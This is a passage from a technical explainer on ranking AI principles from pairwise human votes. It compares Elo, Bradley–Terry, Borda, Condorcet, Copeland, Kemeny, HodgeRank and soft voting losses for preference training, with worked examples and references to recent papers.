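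Tang and colleagues show that this is gradient descent on the loss from a single comparison, with *K* as the step size. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) derives both the Elo-style update and the update for a batch of results from the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. Elo ratings normally use a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of Bradley–Terry score is about 174 Elo points, so A's fitted lead over C is 53 points.

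Each step starts from the scores left by the previous one, so the result depends on the order of the votes. For example, suppose only the five votes between A and C are used, both scores start at zero and *K* is 0.5. A finishes 0.19 ahead if C's three wins come first, but C finishes 0.78 ahead if A's two wins come first.

A smaller step reduces the problem, but the scores change more slowly. With *K* at 0.1, C leads by 0.06 in one order and 0.12 in the other, whereas a full fit to these five votes would put C ahead by 0.41. It would take many more votes to reach that gap.

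Elo gives recent games more influence, which is useful in chess because players improve and decline. Principles don't change in this way, and there is no obvious reason to give later survey responses more weight than earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead whenever the full record of comparisons is available. Elo remains useful on a live website because updating the scores after each vote takes very little computation.

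Researchers also use "Elo" for scores that involve no sequential updates, so the name can mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports Elo scores from human comparisons at OpenAI, but uses Elo only as the scale. The scores come from a model fitted to all the comparisons together, so they don't depend on the order of the votes.

### When there is no finite fit

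If a principle wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss a little further, so gradient descent never stops raising it. Likewise, the score of a principle that loses every comparison falls without limit. The problem can also affect groups of principles, for example when safety principles win every comparison against style principles.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that a finite and unique fit exists if and only if, however one divides the principles into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every principle to every other. The five-rater table meets this condition. B never beat A directly, but B beat C twice and C beat A three times. If the two raters who chose B over C had chosen C instead, B would have lost all ten of its comparisons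 and its score would fall without limit.

This problem comes up constantly in surveys that accept new suggestions, because a statement with only one vote has either won or lost all its comparisons. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme scores. Newman suggests a version that amounts to giving each principle one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average rival. All Our Ideas makes the same correction in its simple score.

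For the five raters, this correction shrinks the scores to 0.51 for A, 0.25 for C and −0.79 for B. Two imaginary comparisons would make almost no difference to a principle with hundreds of real ones, but they matter a great deal for a new principle. If its only vote is a win over an average principle, it gets a 67% chance of beating another average principle, based on one real result and two imaginary ones.

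Regularisation also produces a single ranking of two groups of principles when no vote compares a principle from one group with a principle from the other. Suppose one survey page compares only safety principles and another compares only style principles. Regularisation centres each group's scores near zero, so the best style principle may rank above most safety principles. That order comes from the assumption that both groups are average, not from any vote.

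Even when a finite fit exists, only a few comparisons may connect two groups of principles. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a measure of how well the comparisons link the items. They prove that weak links loosen the guarantee on the scores' accuracy, and in their simulations weak links reliably led to poor accuracy. Strong links alone weren't enough, because items with nearly equal scores were still hard to order. A survey designer can't change how close two principles are in people's opinion but can make sure that comparisons connect the whole list.

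### Error bars

The bootstrap is a common way to measure uncertainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version for Elo scores that draws a new set of comparisons at random from the original ones, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the scores. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. McAleese and colleagues also used a bootstrap for their fitted scores.

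When each person makes many comparisons, it is better to resample whole raters than individual votes, because one rater's answers tend to be correlated and treating them as independent can make the intervals too narrow.

For the five raters, we can work out every possible draw. A comes first in 66% of them and C in the other 34%, so five raters are far too few to settle which principle leads. In about 9% of the draws, one principle wins every comparison, so the fit needs regularisation to give finite scores.

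The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample. With 5,000 raters in the same proportions, A would come first in almost every draw, with a narrow error bar, even though three-fifths of the raters would still prefer C to A.

### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues show that if no set of scores can reproduce people's choices, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the actual choice shares. "Closest" means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over pairs with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

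In the five-rater example, the total loss is 10.40 at equal scores, and fitting reduces it to 8.39. Of that, 6.73 would remain even if the model matched every cell of the table exactly, because the raters split 3 to 2 on two of the pairs. The other 1.66 is the divergence, the extra loss from giving each principle a single score. Five raters could produce a divergence of this size by chance. If the proportions held in a larger sample, the divergence per vote would stay the same.

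Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation to check the theory. They generated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, then altered the probabilities so that no set of scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average where the model was right and by 6.6 where it was wrong. Scores can therefore be stable from one large survey to the next and still poorly predict what people choose in particular pairs.

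Because of this weighting, the ranking can change with how often the organisers show each pair, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the organisers had collected ten comparisons of A with C instead of five, and C had still won 60% of them, the fit would have put A and C level. With more than ten at the same win rate, C would have come first.

Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight real datasets, including nearly 1.5 million votes comparing chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet on most of them, Elo or a close variant predicted results better than more flexible methods that allow for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They explain this by dividing the prediction error into two parts, one from the model having the wrong form and one from not yet having learned the best scores. Flexible methods reduce the first but need much more data to reduce the second.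 The flexible methods did better on the card game *Hearthstone*, where the data covered 62,453 games between only 27 types of deck.

Whether to use a model therefore depends on the length of the list as well as the number of votes. If 1,000 people each make 20 comparisons between articles of an eleven-article charter, every pair gets about 364 votes, and the organisers can read people's choices directly from the table. With 136 statements, the same 20,000 votes give only about two per pair. The organisers can then learn very little about any one pair from the table, and an imperfect model is likely to predict people's choices better.

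## Counting wins: the Borda score and when it matches a fitted model

The simplest way to rank principles without fitting a model is to count each principle's wins. This total is its Borda score, after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In the five-rater example, A ("admit uncertainty") has 7 wins, C ("respect the user's choices") has 6 and B ("explain your reasons") has 2, so A comes first.

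Elections that use the Borda rule usually award points. With three candidates, a ballot gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. A gets two points from each of the two raters who put it first and one from each of the other three. This again makes 7, the same as its number of wins, because a candidate gets one point for each rival below it on a ballot.

If some principles come up more often than others, raw win totals favor them. Dividing wins by comparisons avoids this and gives A 70%, C 60% and B 20%. Gölz and colleagues (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a limit on how far such a share is likely to be from its value with an unlimited number of raters. The limit tightens with more raters and, up to a point, with more answers per rater. Extra answers from one person help only so much because they provide no information about anyone else's preferences.

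### What counting has in its favour

Anyone with the table can check a Borda ranking by addition. Nobody has to choose a step size or penalty, and someone whose suggestion did badly can see which other suggestions it lost to. This matters in a public exercise, where people have to trust a result that each of them influenced only slightly.

Counting also uses every comparison. A's 5–0 win over B adds five to A's total, while C's 3–2 win over A adds three to C's. A rule based only on who won each pair would treat these two wins as equal.

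The main values-based argument for Borda is that it favours principles with broad support. Halpern and colleagues describe it as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so it tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly opposes. In the example, two raters rank C last and none rank A last. Someone who thinks a constitution should be tolerable to everyone it affects has a reason to rank A first.

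The usual objection is that such a rule rewards blandness. Suppose ten raters rank four principles, six of them in one order and four in another:

| Principle | Six raters | Four raters | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | 2nd | 2nd | 20 |
| Never take sides in politics | 1st | 4th | 18 |
| Say which side the evidence supports | 3rd | 1st | 18 |
| Keep answers short | 4th | 3rd | 4 |

"Be polite" comes first under Borda, although no rater ranked it first and six of the ten ranked political neutrality first. Defenders of Borda can answer that the other four ranked neutrality last and would also have to accept it if it won.

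The objection matters more when the ranking is used to choose only a few principles. A constitution with room for fifty can include both politeness and neutrality, but if there is room for only five, bland principles may take places from ones that would have changed the model's behaviour more. The objection also applies to the live scores on All Our Ideas, where the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them came near the top in 2023.

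Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning*. C's three supporters prefer A to B. If two of them choose B over A, A drops to 5 wins, B rises to 4 and C wins with 6. This works only if they know that A is C's main rival and the survey shows them A against B.

### Votes that contain errors

Some research on Borda comes from "virtual democracy", in which a computer learns a model of each person's preferences and the models then vote on new cases. The models make mistakes, so the voting rule should ideally give the same result on the predicted preferences as on the real ones. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove that Borda is robust in this sense. They also prove that no rule in a wide family that follows the majority in each pair is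 robust.

This is probably because a majority can rest on a single vote, so one error can reverse it, whereas a Borda score adds up results against many rivals, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The finding probably also holds for raters who misread a question or click the wrong button, although their mistakes may not follow the pattern that the proof assumes. It doesn't help when two totals are close. A leads C by one win, so a single mistaken answer comparing the two would put C ahead.

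Lee and colleagues put virtual democracy into practice in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, which transports donated food, on deciding which organisation should receive each donation, a choice that involves a trade-off between efficiency and equity. Procaccia's lecture slides, *Social Choice and AI*, list the participants as three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. Each helped build a model of their own views. For each new donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a recommendation. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary, *We Build AI participatory framework for algorithmic governance*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness.

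That project used fitted models to estimate what each person would say about a case they hadn't seen, and counting to settle disagreements between people. Salganik and Levy's full method for All Our Ideas uses fitting and counting in much the same way.

Borda also did well in simulations of peer grading, where each student ranks a small bundle of classmates' papers and a rule combines these partial rankings. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) compares it with two other methods for 1,000 students, at noise levels from perfect grading to 50%. Whenever there was any noise, Borda put the most pairs in the correct order. With perfect grading, a method that follows graders one at a time in random order did marginally better, but its results varied widely once the grading became noisy. Each student saw only a small part of the whole, as does someone rating a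 long list of principles, but the papers had a correct order and principles do not.

### Why a fitted model gives the same order

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, under three conditions, the Bradley–Terry model ranks principles exactly as Borda does, even when the model is wrong about how people choose. First, the analyst knows the true win share for every pair. Second, each principle has its own score, which can take any value. Third, the organisers pick both members of each pair independently from the same distribution, so that every principle faces the same mix of rivals.

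Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the probability of picking principle *j*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* the share of people who prefer *i* to *j*. The Borda score of *i*, as an average win share, is

*B<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* *p<sub>ij</sub>*.

Independent picks sometimes pair a principle with itself, and the formula counts this as half a win.

The proof has three steps:

1. At the lowest point of the loss, each principle's expected wins equal its actual wins. So *B<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* σ(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*), where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the fitted score of *i* and σ is the logistic curve.
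2. Define *f*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* σ(*t* − *s<sub>j</sub>*), the average win share that a principle with score *t* would have against this mix of rivals. Then *B<sub>i</sub>* = *f*(*s<sub>i</sub>*), with the same function *f* for every principle.
3. The logistic curve always rises, so *f* does too. A principle therefore has a higher fitted score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

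We can check this with the five raters' table, where the fitted scores are 0.62 for A, 0.31 for C and −0.93 for B. Applying *f* to these scores gives about 63%, 57% and 30%. The Borda win shares are 70%, 60% and 20%, and including the imaginary comparison of each principle with itself moves them towards one half, to the same figures.

The result also holds for finitely many votes if every pair has the same number of votes, because the observed shares can then replace the true ones. A principle that wins all its comparisons has no finite score, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order still matches Borda's when the fit includes a penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds another rising term to *f*, the same for every principle.

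Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments and also find it in later papers by Bradley and Terry, Lester Ford, Daniels, and Jech. All of them assumed that the model had generated the results, so each player had a true strength to discover. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk, and Yeganova published a version close to the modern theorem in 2009.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to training language models on human choices. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering. The theorem shows that when raters hold different values, the fit produces the order a Borda vote would have given, rather than a true order.

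They checked this in a simulation with items numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an item below 0.8 at its own number. For items from 0.8 up, half of people value the item at twice its number and half value it at nothing. Every item's average value therefore equals its number, and item 1 has the highest average. But item 1's Borda win share is only 55%, compared with 89% for item 0.79, which everyone values equally. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda shares, not the average values. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons from raters with different values has therefore accepted a ranking that favors compromise, as Borda does.

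### Where the match breaks down

Real surveys rarely compare every pair equally often. On All Our Ideas, a statement added in the last week of a survey will have been compared with few of the others. If most of those are popular, its win share will be too low. A fitted model allows for their strength, so the two methods can rank the statements differently.

The condition that every principle has its own score holds in an ordinary survey of principles. It fails when a program calculates scores from features of the text, as a developer might do to estimate the score of a new suggestion before anyone has voted on it. Changing the weight of one feature then changes the scores of many principles. Halpern and colleagues describe one consequence, which Ge and colleagues proved for scores that are weighted sums of features. With a wide class of losses, including Bradley–Terry's, the fitted model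 can rank item B above item A even when every rater prefers A to B.

This happens because the model has only a few weights to fit all the comparisons. The weights that fit best overall may match many other comparisons but get the unanimous one wrong. This can't happen with Borda scores computed from complete rankings. If every rater puts A above B, then on every ballot A beats B and everything that B beats, so A has more wins.

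### The same order with different gaps

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the order of the principles. Win shares cannot go above 100%, while fitted scores have no upper limit, so the model stretches differences near the extremes. If a principle's win share against an average rival rises from 50% to 59%, its fitted score goes up by 0.36, but the same nine-point rise from 90% to 99% raises the score by 2.40.

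The five-rater example has no such extremes, and the gap between C and B is about four times the gap between A and C on both scales. On a long list with a few very popular principles, the relative sizes of the gaps can differ considerably between the two scales. A developer who wants to draw some principles more often than others would therefore have to choose a scale as well as a ranking. Drawing in proportion to wins would select A 47% of the time, C 40% and B 13%. Drawing in proportion to each principle's odds of beating an average rival would select them 51%, 38% and 11% of the time. The votes give no reason to prefer either set of weights, and neither set measures how strongly raters preferred one principle to another, because raters only chose between them.

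### The part that scores can't explain

Borda and Bradley–Terry both return a ranking however badly it fits the votes. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) argues that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability" and proposes a method for producing one, now usually called HodgeRank.

In HodgeRank, the "gradient" is the part of the margins that a single set of scores can explain, whereas in gradient descent it is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Scores are like heights on a hill, where the climb between two points is the difference in their heights, so a walk that returns to its starting point has no net climb. If the margins also sum to zero around every loop, scores explain them completely. Otherwise, scores leave the cyclic part of the margins unexplained.

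HodgeRank measures the margin for A over B as the share of raters who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. In the example this is 1 for A over B, 0.2 for C over A and 0.2 for C over B. The method then finds the scores whose differences come closest to these margins, by minimising the sum of squared errors. When every pair has the same number of votes, a principle's score is simply its average margin, counting zero for itself:

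- A: (1 − 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.27
- C: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13
- B: (−1 − 0.2 + 0)/3 = −0.40

These are the Borda scores on another scale, and this time the gaps between scores keep exactly the same proportions. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of Borda, because least squares also works when some pairs have few votes or none.

The scores leave the same amount unexplained in each pair:

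| Pair | Actual margin | Margin from scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B over C | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

The remainder forms a cycle, from A over B to B over C to C over A, with a strength of one third in each pair. The majorities don't form a cycle, since C beats both A and B, but the sizes of their margins are inconsistent. If the margins were additive, A's margin of 1 over B and B's margin of −0.2 over C would put A ahead of C by 0.8, but A is behind C by 0.2.

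Jiang and colleagues measure the remainder as the circular share of the sum of squared margins. Here the circular part is 3 × 0.33², or about 0.33, and the total is 1² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 1.08, so the share is about 31%.

They also calculate the ratio of the circular part to the fitted margin for each pair, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the pair's order is doubtful. The ratio is 0.5 for A and B, about 0.6 for C and B, and 2.5 for A and C. Only A and C exceeds 1, and it is also the only pair where the Borda ranking contradicts the majority. An organisation that publishes a ranking could print these ratios next to it so that readers know which positions to distrust.

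Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films from Netflix's ratings data, comparing films that the same customer had rated in the same month. The circular share was 30%. The only pair with ratios above 1 was *Witness* and *October Sky*, which had 3.6 in one group of three films and 4.1 in another. Ranking methods also disagreed about which of the two should be higher. But their fitted scores were almost equal, at 0.107 and 0.111, and dividing by such a small gap makes any ratio large. The warning may therefore mean little more than that the two films were too close to separate.

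The overall percentage also needs careful interpretation, because random votes produce circles too. If everyone tossed a coin and all pairs had equal numbers of votes, the circular share for *n* principles would average (*n* − 2)/*n*. This is 67% for six items, so the films' 30% suggests that a real order explains much of the data. For three principles it is 33%, so the five raters' 31% is no evidence of anything more than chance. If 5,000 raters split in the same proportions, there would be very little noise, and the 31% would reflect a real pattern in people's preferences.

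When some pairs have no votes, circles can be local or global. A local circle connects three principles that raters have compared with one another. A global circle follows a longer loop and doesn't show up in any group of three. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets' votes might form one circle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. A ranking with mostly local circles is therefore reliable about broad tiers but not about the order within them. Large global circles would cast doubt on the tiers too.

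### Counting and fitting with a limited number of votes

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, who found in simulation that fitting did better than counting when comparisons were scarce, also tested what happens as the number of comparisons grows from 500 to 20,000. They drew the true values of the 100 items from a normal distribution and allowed ties, with a probability of one third for equal items and less for items further apart. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds and measured the correlation between estimated and true values.

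Counting wins did much better once there were enough comparisons to cover all 4,950 pairs. When each pair had been compared once, the correlation was about 0.96. The Bradley–Terry fit, which used randomly chosen pairs, needed about 20,000 comparisons to reach the same correlation.

This is not a fair test of counting against fitting, because the method of choosing pairs also changed. When 4,950 comparisons are spread at random over 4,950 pairs, about 37% of the pairs get none. Elo ratings from a complete round also reached about 0.96, so comparing every pair once probably explains most of the advantage. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same complete round would have given the same order as the count. The fitting program also took only 20 small gradient steps, so it may have stopped before reaching the best-fitting scores. The advantage may not have been large, since Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos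 remark that the other methods performed similarly with the same number of comparisons as the complete round.

The choice of pairs may therefore matter more to a survey's organisers than the choice between counting and fitting. For example, 20,000 comparisons would be enough to show every pair of the 136 statements in the 2023 survey twice. Counting wins over those two rounds would give the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit, and anyone could check the count. This requires a fixed list of statements, so people would have to submit their suggestions before voting starts.

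The most efficient method in the simulation chose the pairs whose results were hardest to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and counting wins over complete rounds clearly overtook it only after more than 15,000. But this method is harder to combine with counting. When each principle mostly meets rivals of about its own strength, strong and weak principles both win about half their comparisons. Their win shares are then a poor guide to their order, and only a method that accounts for the rivals each one faced can rank them.

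## Following the majority in each pair

Among the five raters, C ("respect the user's choices") beats both A ("admit uncertainty") and B ("explain your reasons") by 3 to 2. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the principle that a majority prefers to each of the others. But Borda and Bradley–Terry both rank A first.

Supporters of majority rules object that this overrides the raters' direct comparison of A and C. Suppose a user wants a plain yes or no on something the model is unsure about. Admitting uncertainty (A) then conflicts with respecting the user's choice (C), and three of the five raters think the user's choice matters more. Borda still ranks A above C because all five raters prefer A to B, which seems to have little to do with the conflict between A and C. If the organisers dropped B, C would win under Borda too, by 3 to 2. But a Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner whichever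 rivals the organisers drop.

There is also a political argument for a developer to put C first instead of A. A majority of raters can agree on a principle they would rather have first than A, but no majority can agree on a replacement for C.

### Copeland and Kemeny

The Copeland rule ranks principles by how many others each one beats by majority, so a 5–0 win counts the same as a 3–2 win. C beats two, A beats one and B beats none, so the ranking is C, A, B.

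The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. With three principles there are only six rankings to check:

| Ranking | Comparisons it contradicts (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 4 |
| A, C, B | 5 |
| A, B, C | 6 |
| C, B, A | 9 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| B, A, C | 11 |

The Kemeny method also gives C, A, B. This ranking contradicts four of the raters' comparisons, two that prefer A to C and two that prefer B to C. The Borda ranking, A, C, B, contradicts five.

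Kemeny also has a statistical justification. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, trace it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the 18th century imagined that there is one true ranking and that voters perceive it imperfectly. Suppose every comparison has the same chance *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. The probability of the raters' answers is then the product of one factor of *p* for each comparison that fits the true ranking and one factor of 1 − *p* for each that contradicts it. The ranking with the fewest contradictions therefore makes the answers most probable. For the five raters, the best estimate of *p* is 11/15, which makes their answers 2.75 times as probable if the true ranking is C, A, B as if it is A, C, B.

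Bradley–Terry also assumes a hidden truth, but it assumes that mistakes are less likely when two principles are far apart. The 5–0 result therefore suggests that A is far above B, and it raises A's score. In Condorcet's model, a mistake is equally likely in every pair, so the same result suggests only that A is above B.

### When the majorities form a cycle

Suppose one of C's three supporters moves B from last place to first, changing that ballot from C, A, B to B, C, A. Now A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. Every rater has a consistent order, but the majorities go round in a circle. There is no Condorcet winner, and the rules respond differently:

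| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda | A first with 6 wins, then C with 5 and B with 4 |
| Copeland | A three-way tie, with one majority win each |
| Kemeny | A tie between A, B, C and C, A, B, which each contradict 6 comparisons |

When majorities form a cycle, every ranking must overrule at least one of them. In a cycle of three, Kemeny's method overrules the narrowest, and here two are tied for narrowest. With hundreds of raters, an exact tie would be unlikely, but a few votes could still determine which principle comes first.

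Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point by giving each principle a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each draw a principle, and the player whose principle has the majority wins points equal to its margin. A player who draws from a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. For this cycle, the lottery draws C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and a player who drew B often would lose heavily to an opponent who drew A.

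The lottery could suit a developer who draws principles at random during training. It is less useful when there is a Condorcet winner, because it then gives that principle a probability of 100%. With the original five ballots, the model would train only on "respect the user's choices".

### The cost of an exact Kemeny ranking

A computer can find Copeland scores by reading through the table just once. Kemeny's method compares whole rankings, and the number of possible rankings grows extremely fast with the number of principles. Eleven principles have about 40 million possible rankings, which a computer can still check one by one. For the 136 statements in the 2023 survey on AI risk, the number of possible rankings is 233 digits long.

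If the majorities contain no cycles, ranking the principles in majority order contradicts the fewest comparisons possible in every pair, so there is no need to search for a better ranking. Cycles make the problem hard because they can overlap, so overruling one majority may affect the best way to break several cycles.

A program can skip many rankings. For example, if every principle in one group beats every principle outside it, the whole group must come first, and the program can order the two parts separately. That doesn't help when cycles link most of the list into one large group. Lanctot and colleagues describe exact Kemeny as requiring too much computation for long lists, and in their tests they computed it only for up to ten alternatives.

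### Changing the loss changes the rule

Gradient descent can approximate a Kemeny ranking if it minimises a different loss. Lanctot and colleagues call their method Soft Condorcet Optimization and designed it for ranking AI systems. Each item still gets a score, but the loss for one comparison is

1/(1 + e<sup>(*s*<sub>winner</sub> − *s*<sub>loser</sub>)/τ</sup>),

where the "temperature" τ controls how sharply the loss changes around a tie. If the winner's score is well above the loser's, the loss is close to 0. If it is well below, the loss is close to 1. The total is therefore a smoothed count of contradicted comparisons, which is what Kemeny minimises.

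With τ = 1, the two losses compare as follows:

| Winner's score minus loser's | Bradley–Terry loss | Soft Condorcet loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger, so minimizing it may put a close pair in the wrong order to avoid a large error elsewhere. Under the Soft Condorcet loss, no single comparison can add more than 1 to the loss.

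The gradient also differs. Let *n<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of raters who prefer *i* to *j*, and let *p<sub>ij</sub>* = σ((*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)/τ). Each step changes the score of *i* in proportion to

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*n<sub>ij</sub>* − *n<sub>ji</sub>*) *p<sub>ij</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*).

The first factor is the margin in votes. The second is largest when the two scores are equal and shrinks towards zero as they move apart.

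Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on the five ballots in this example. When the scores are equal, only the margins matter. A's margins add up to 4, C's to 2 and B's to −6, so the first steps produce the Borda order, A, C, B. As A's score moves further above B's, A's 5–0 win over B has less and less effect. With τ = 1, C starts to catch up with A once A is about 1.7 ahead of B. With a step size of 0.1, the scores were still in the Borda order after 50 steps and reached the Kemeny order, C, A, B, after 115.

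Lanctot and colleagues prove that raising a Condorcet winner's score always reduces this loss, because its margin over every rival is positive. If scores are limited to a fixed range, minimizing the loss gives the Condorcet winner the highest permitted score. Without that limit, its score would keep rising forever.

But gradient descent may not find that point. The loss can have several low points, and its gradient fades both when a pair is clearly right and when it is badly wrong. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of preference data from elections, sport and other sources. For lists of up to 500 alternatives, it put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the cases that had one, depending on the length of the list. For longer lists, the figure fell to 56%.

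They could compare the results with exact Kemeny rankings for the 865 sets with ten alternatives or fewer. The average share of pairs in a different order ranged from 0% to 4.3%, depending on the length of the list. It was highest for lists of six, where 4.3% is less than one of the 15 pairs. A typical list of principles is short enough for the method to approximate the Kemeny ranking well.

A further test measured how well the rankings predicted new results, using 31,049 online games of *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 players. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so a random ranking would get 10.5 of them wrong on average. On games held back for testing, Soft Condorcet Optimization got an average of 8.10 pairs wrong per game, while Elo and Copeland both got 8.34.

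Respecting majorities probably doesn't explain this improvement. Lanctot and colleagues also tried the Fenchel–Young loss, which weights each error by how many places an item is from where the voter put it. It did slightly better, with 8.05 wrong, although it doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first. On the five ballots, it puts A first. So the same votes and the same kind of algorithm can produce either winner, depending on the loss.

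### Soft losses for language models

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses that would let developers choose a voting rule when they train language models on human comparisons. Its "soft Kemeny" loss is the same function as the Soft Condorcet loss. The paper proves that as τ approaches zero, the best-fitting scores approach a Kemeny ranking, provided the model can represent one.

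Their "soft Copeland" loss for a comparison in which the winner's score is ahead by *d* is

−tanh[β(σ(*d*/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)*d*².

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. The last term, with a small λ, keeps the scores finite. Once a win is clear, extending the lead barely reduces the loss, which is meant to imitate Copeland's practice of counting all wins equally, whatever their margin.

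An and colleagues prove that this loss follows the majority when it is applied to a single pair, but this doesn't imply that it gives the Copeland ranking of a whole list. Averaged over the raters, each pair's first term is multiplied by its margin, so a 5–0 result has five times the weight of a 3–2 result, whereas Copeland weights them equally. If the curve is very steep and λ is tiny, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the number of contradicted comparisons, which is Kemeny's rule. An and colleagues also prove a result about Copeland counts in the limit, but those counts are based on wins according to the model's own scores, not the raters' majorities.

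Developers can get a Copeland ranking more simply by replacing all the votes on each pair with a single majority verdict and then fitting Bradley–Terry. Halpern and colleagues report that this produces the Copeland order, and that many prominent projects already process their data this way, treating the minority's answers as noise. For the five raters, this gives C two wins, A one and B none. Because C wins both of its comparisons, the fit needs a penalty on extreme scores.

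An and colleagues tested their loss functions on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, including clear orders, near-ties and cycles. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. In a separate test that mixed groups with different values, soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner, which Bradley–Terry often missed.

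Puzzlingly, Bradley–Terry was also far from the Kemeny ranking when the alternatives had a clear, consistent order. With enough data, all these rules should agree in that case, so something other than the voting rule, such as unfinished fitting or too few samples, probably contributed. An and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited data, that their tests are synthetic, and that full training may behave differently. They also note that Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies to a new loss. The theorem shows that no voting rule satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

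### When scores depend on features of the text

Voting theorists call such conditions axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, the ranking puts A above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities in all the pairs form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

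The five-rater table already shows Bradley–Terry failing the second. The majorities form the ranking C, A, B, and the model returns A, C, B.

Pareto optimality can also fail when each score must be a weighted sum of an item's features. Ge and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, both axioms can fail for nearly every convex loss, meaning one whose curve never bends downwards. Their counterexample has three main items, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a near-copy of each. A majority ranks the main items in that order, and a minority ranks them in reverse. Every voter places *c*′, the copy of *c*, above *c*.

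The fitted weights depend mainly on separating *a*, *b* and *c*, which differ a great deal, and this gives the first feature a positive weight. But *c*′ has slightly less of that feature than *c*, and its other features don't make up the difference, so it ranks below *c* even though every voter prefers *c*′.

A rule that penalises disagreement with the majority in each pair, instead of with each voter, restores majority consistency whenever weighted sums can produce the majority ranking. But Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can still fail under this rule, and under any other that ranks by weighted sums and uses only the direction of each majority. Weighted sums can't produce every ranking, so such a rule sometimes has to overrule a majority. Because it ignores the size of majorities, it treats a unanimous one the same as a narrow one.

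Ge and colleagues therefore propose a modified Copeland rule. It excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the item with the highest Copeland score among those that can feasibly take it, and fills the other places in the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms but fails a third, separability, which roughly means that if two groups of voters produce the same ranking separately, they should produce it together. Kemeny, restricted to rankings that weighted sums can produce, is separable but can violate unanimity.

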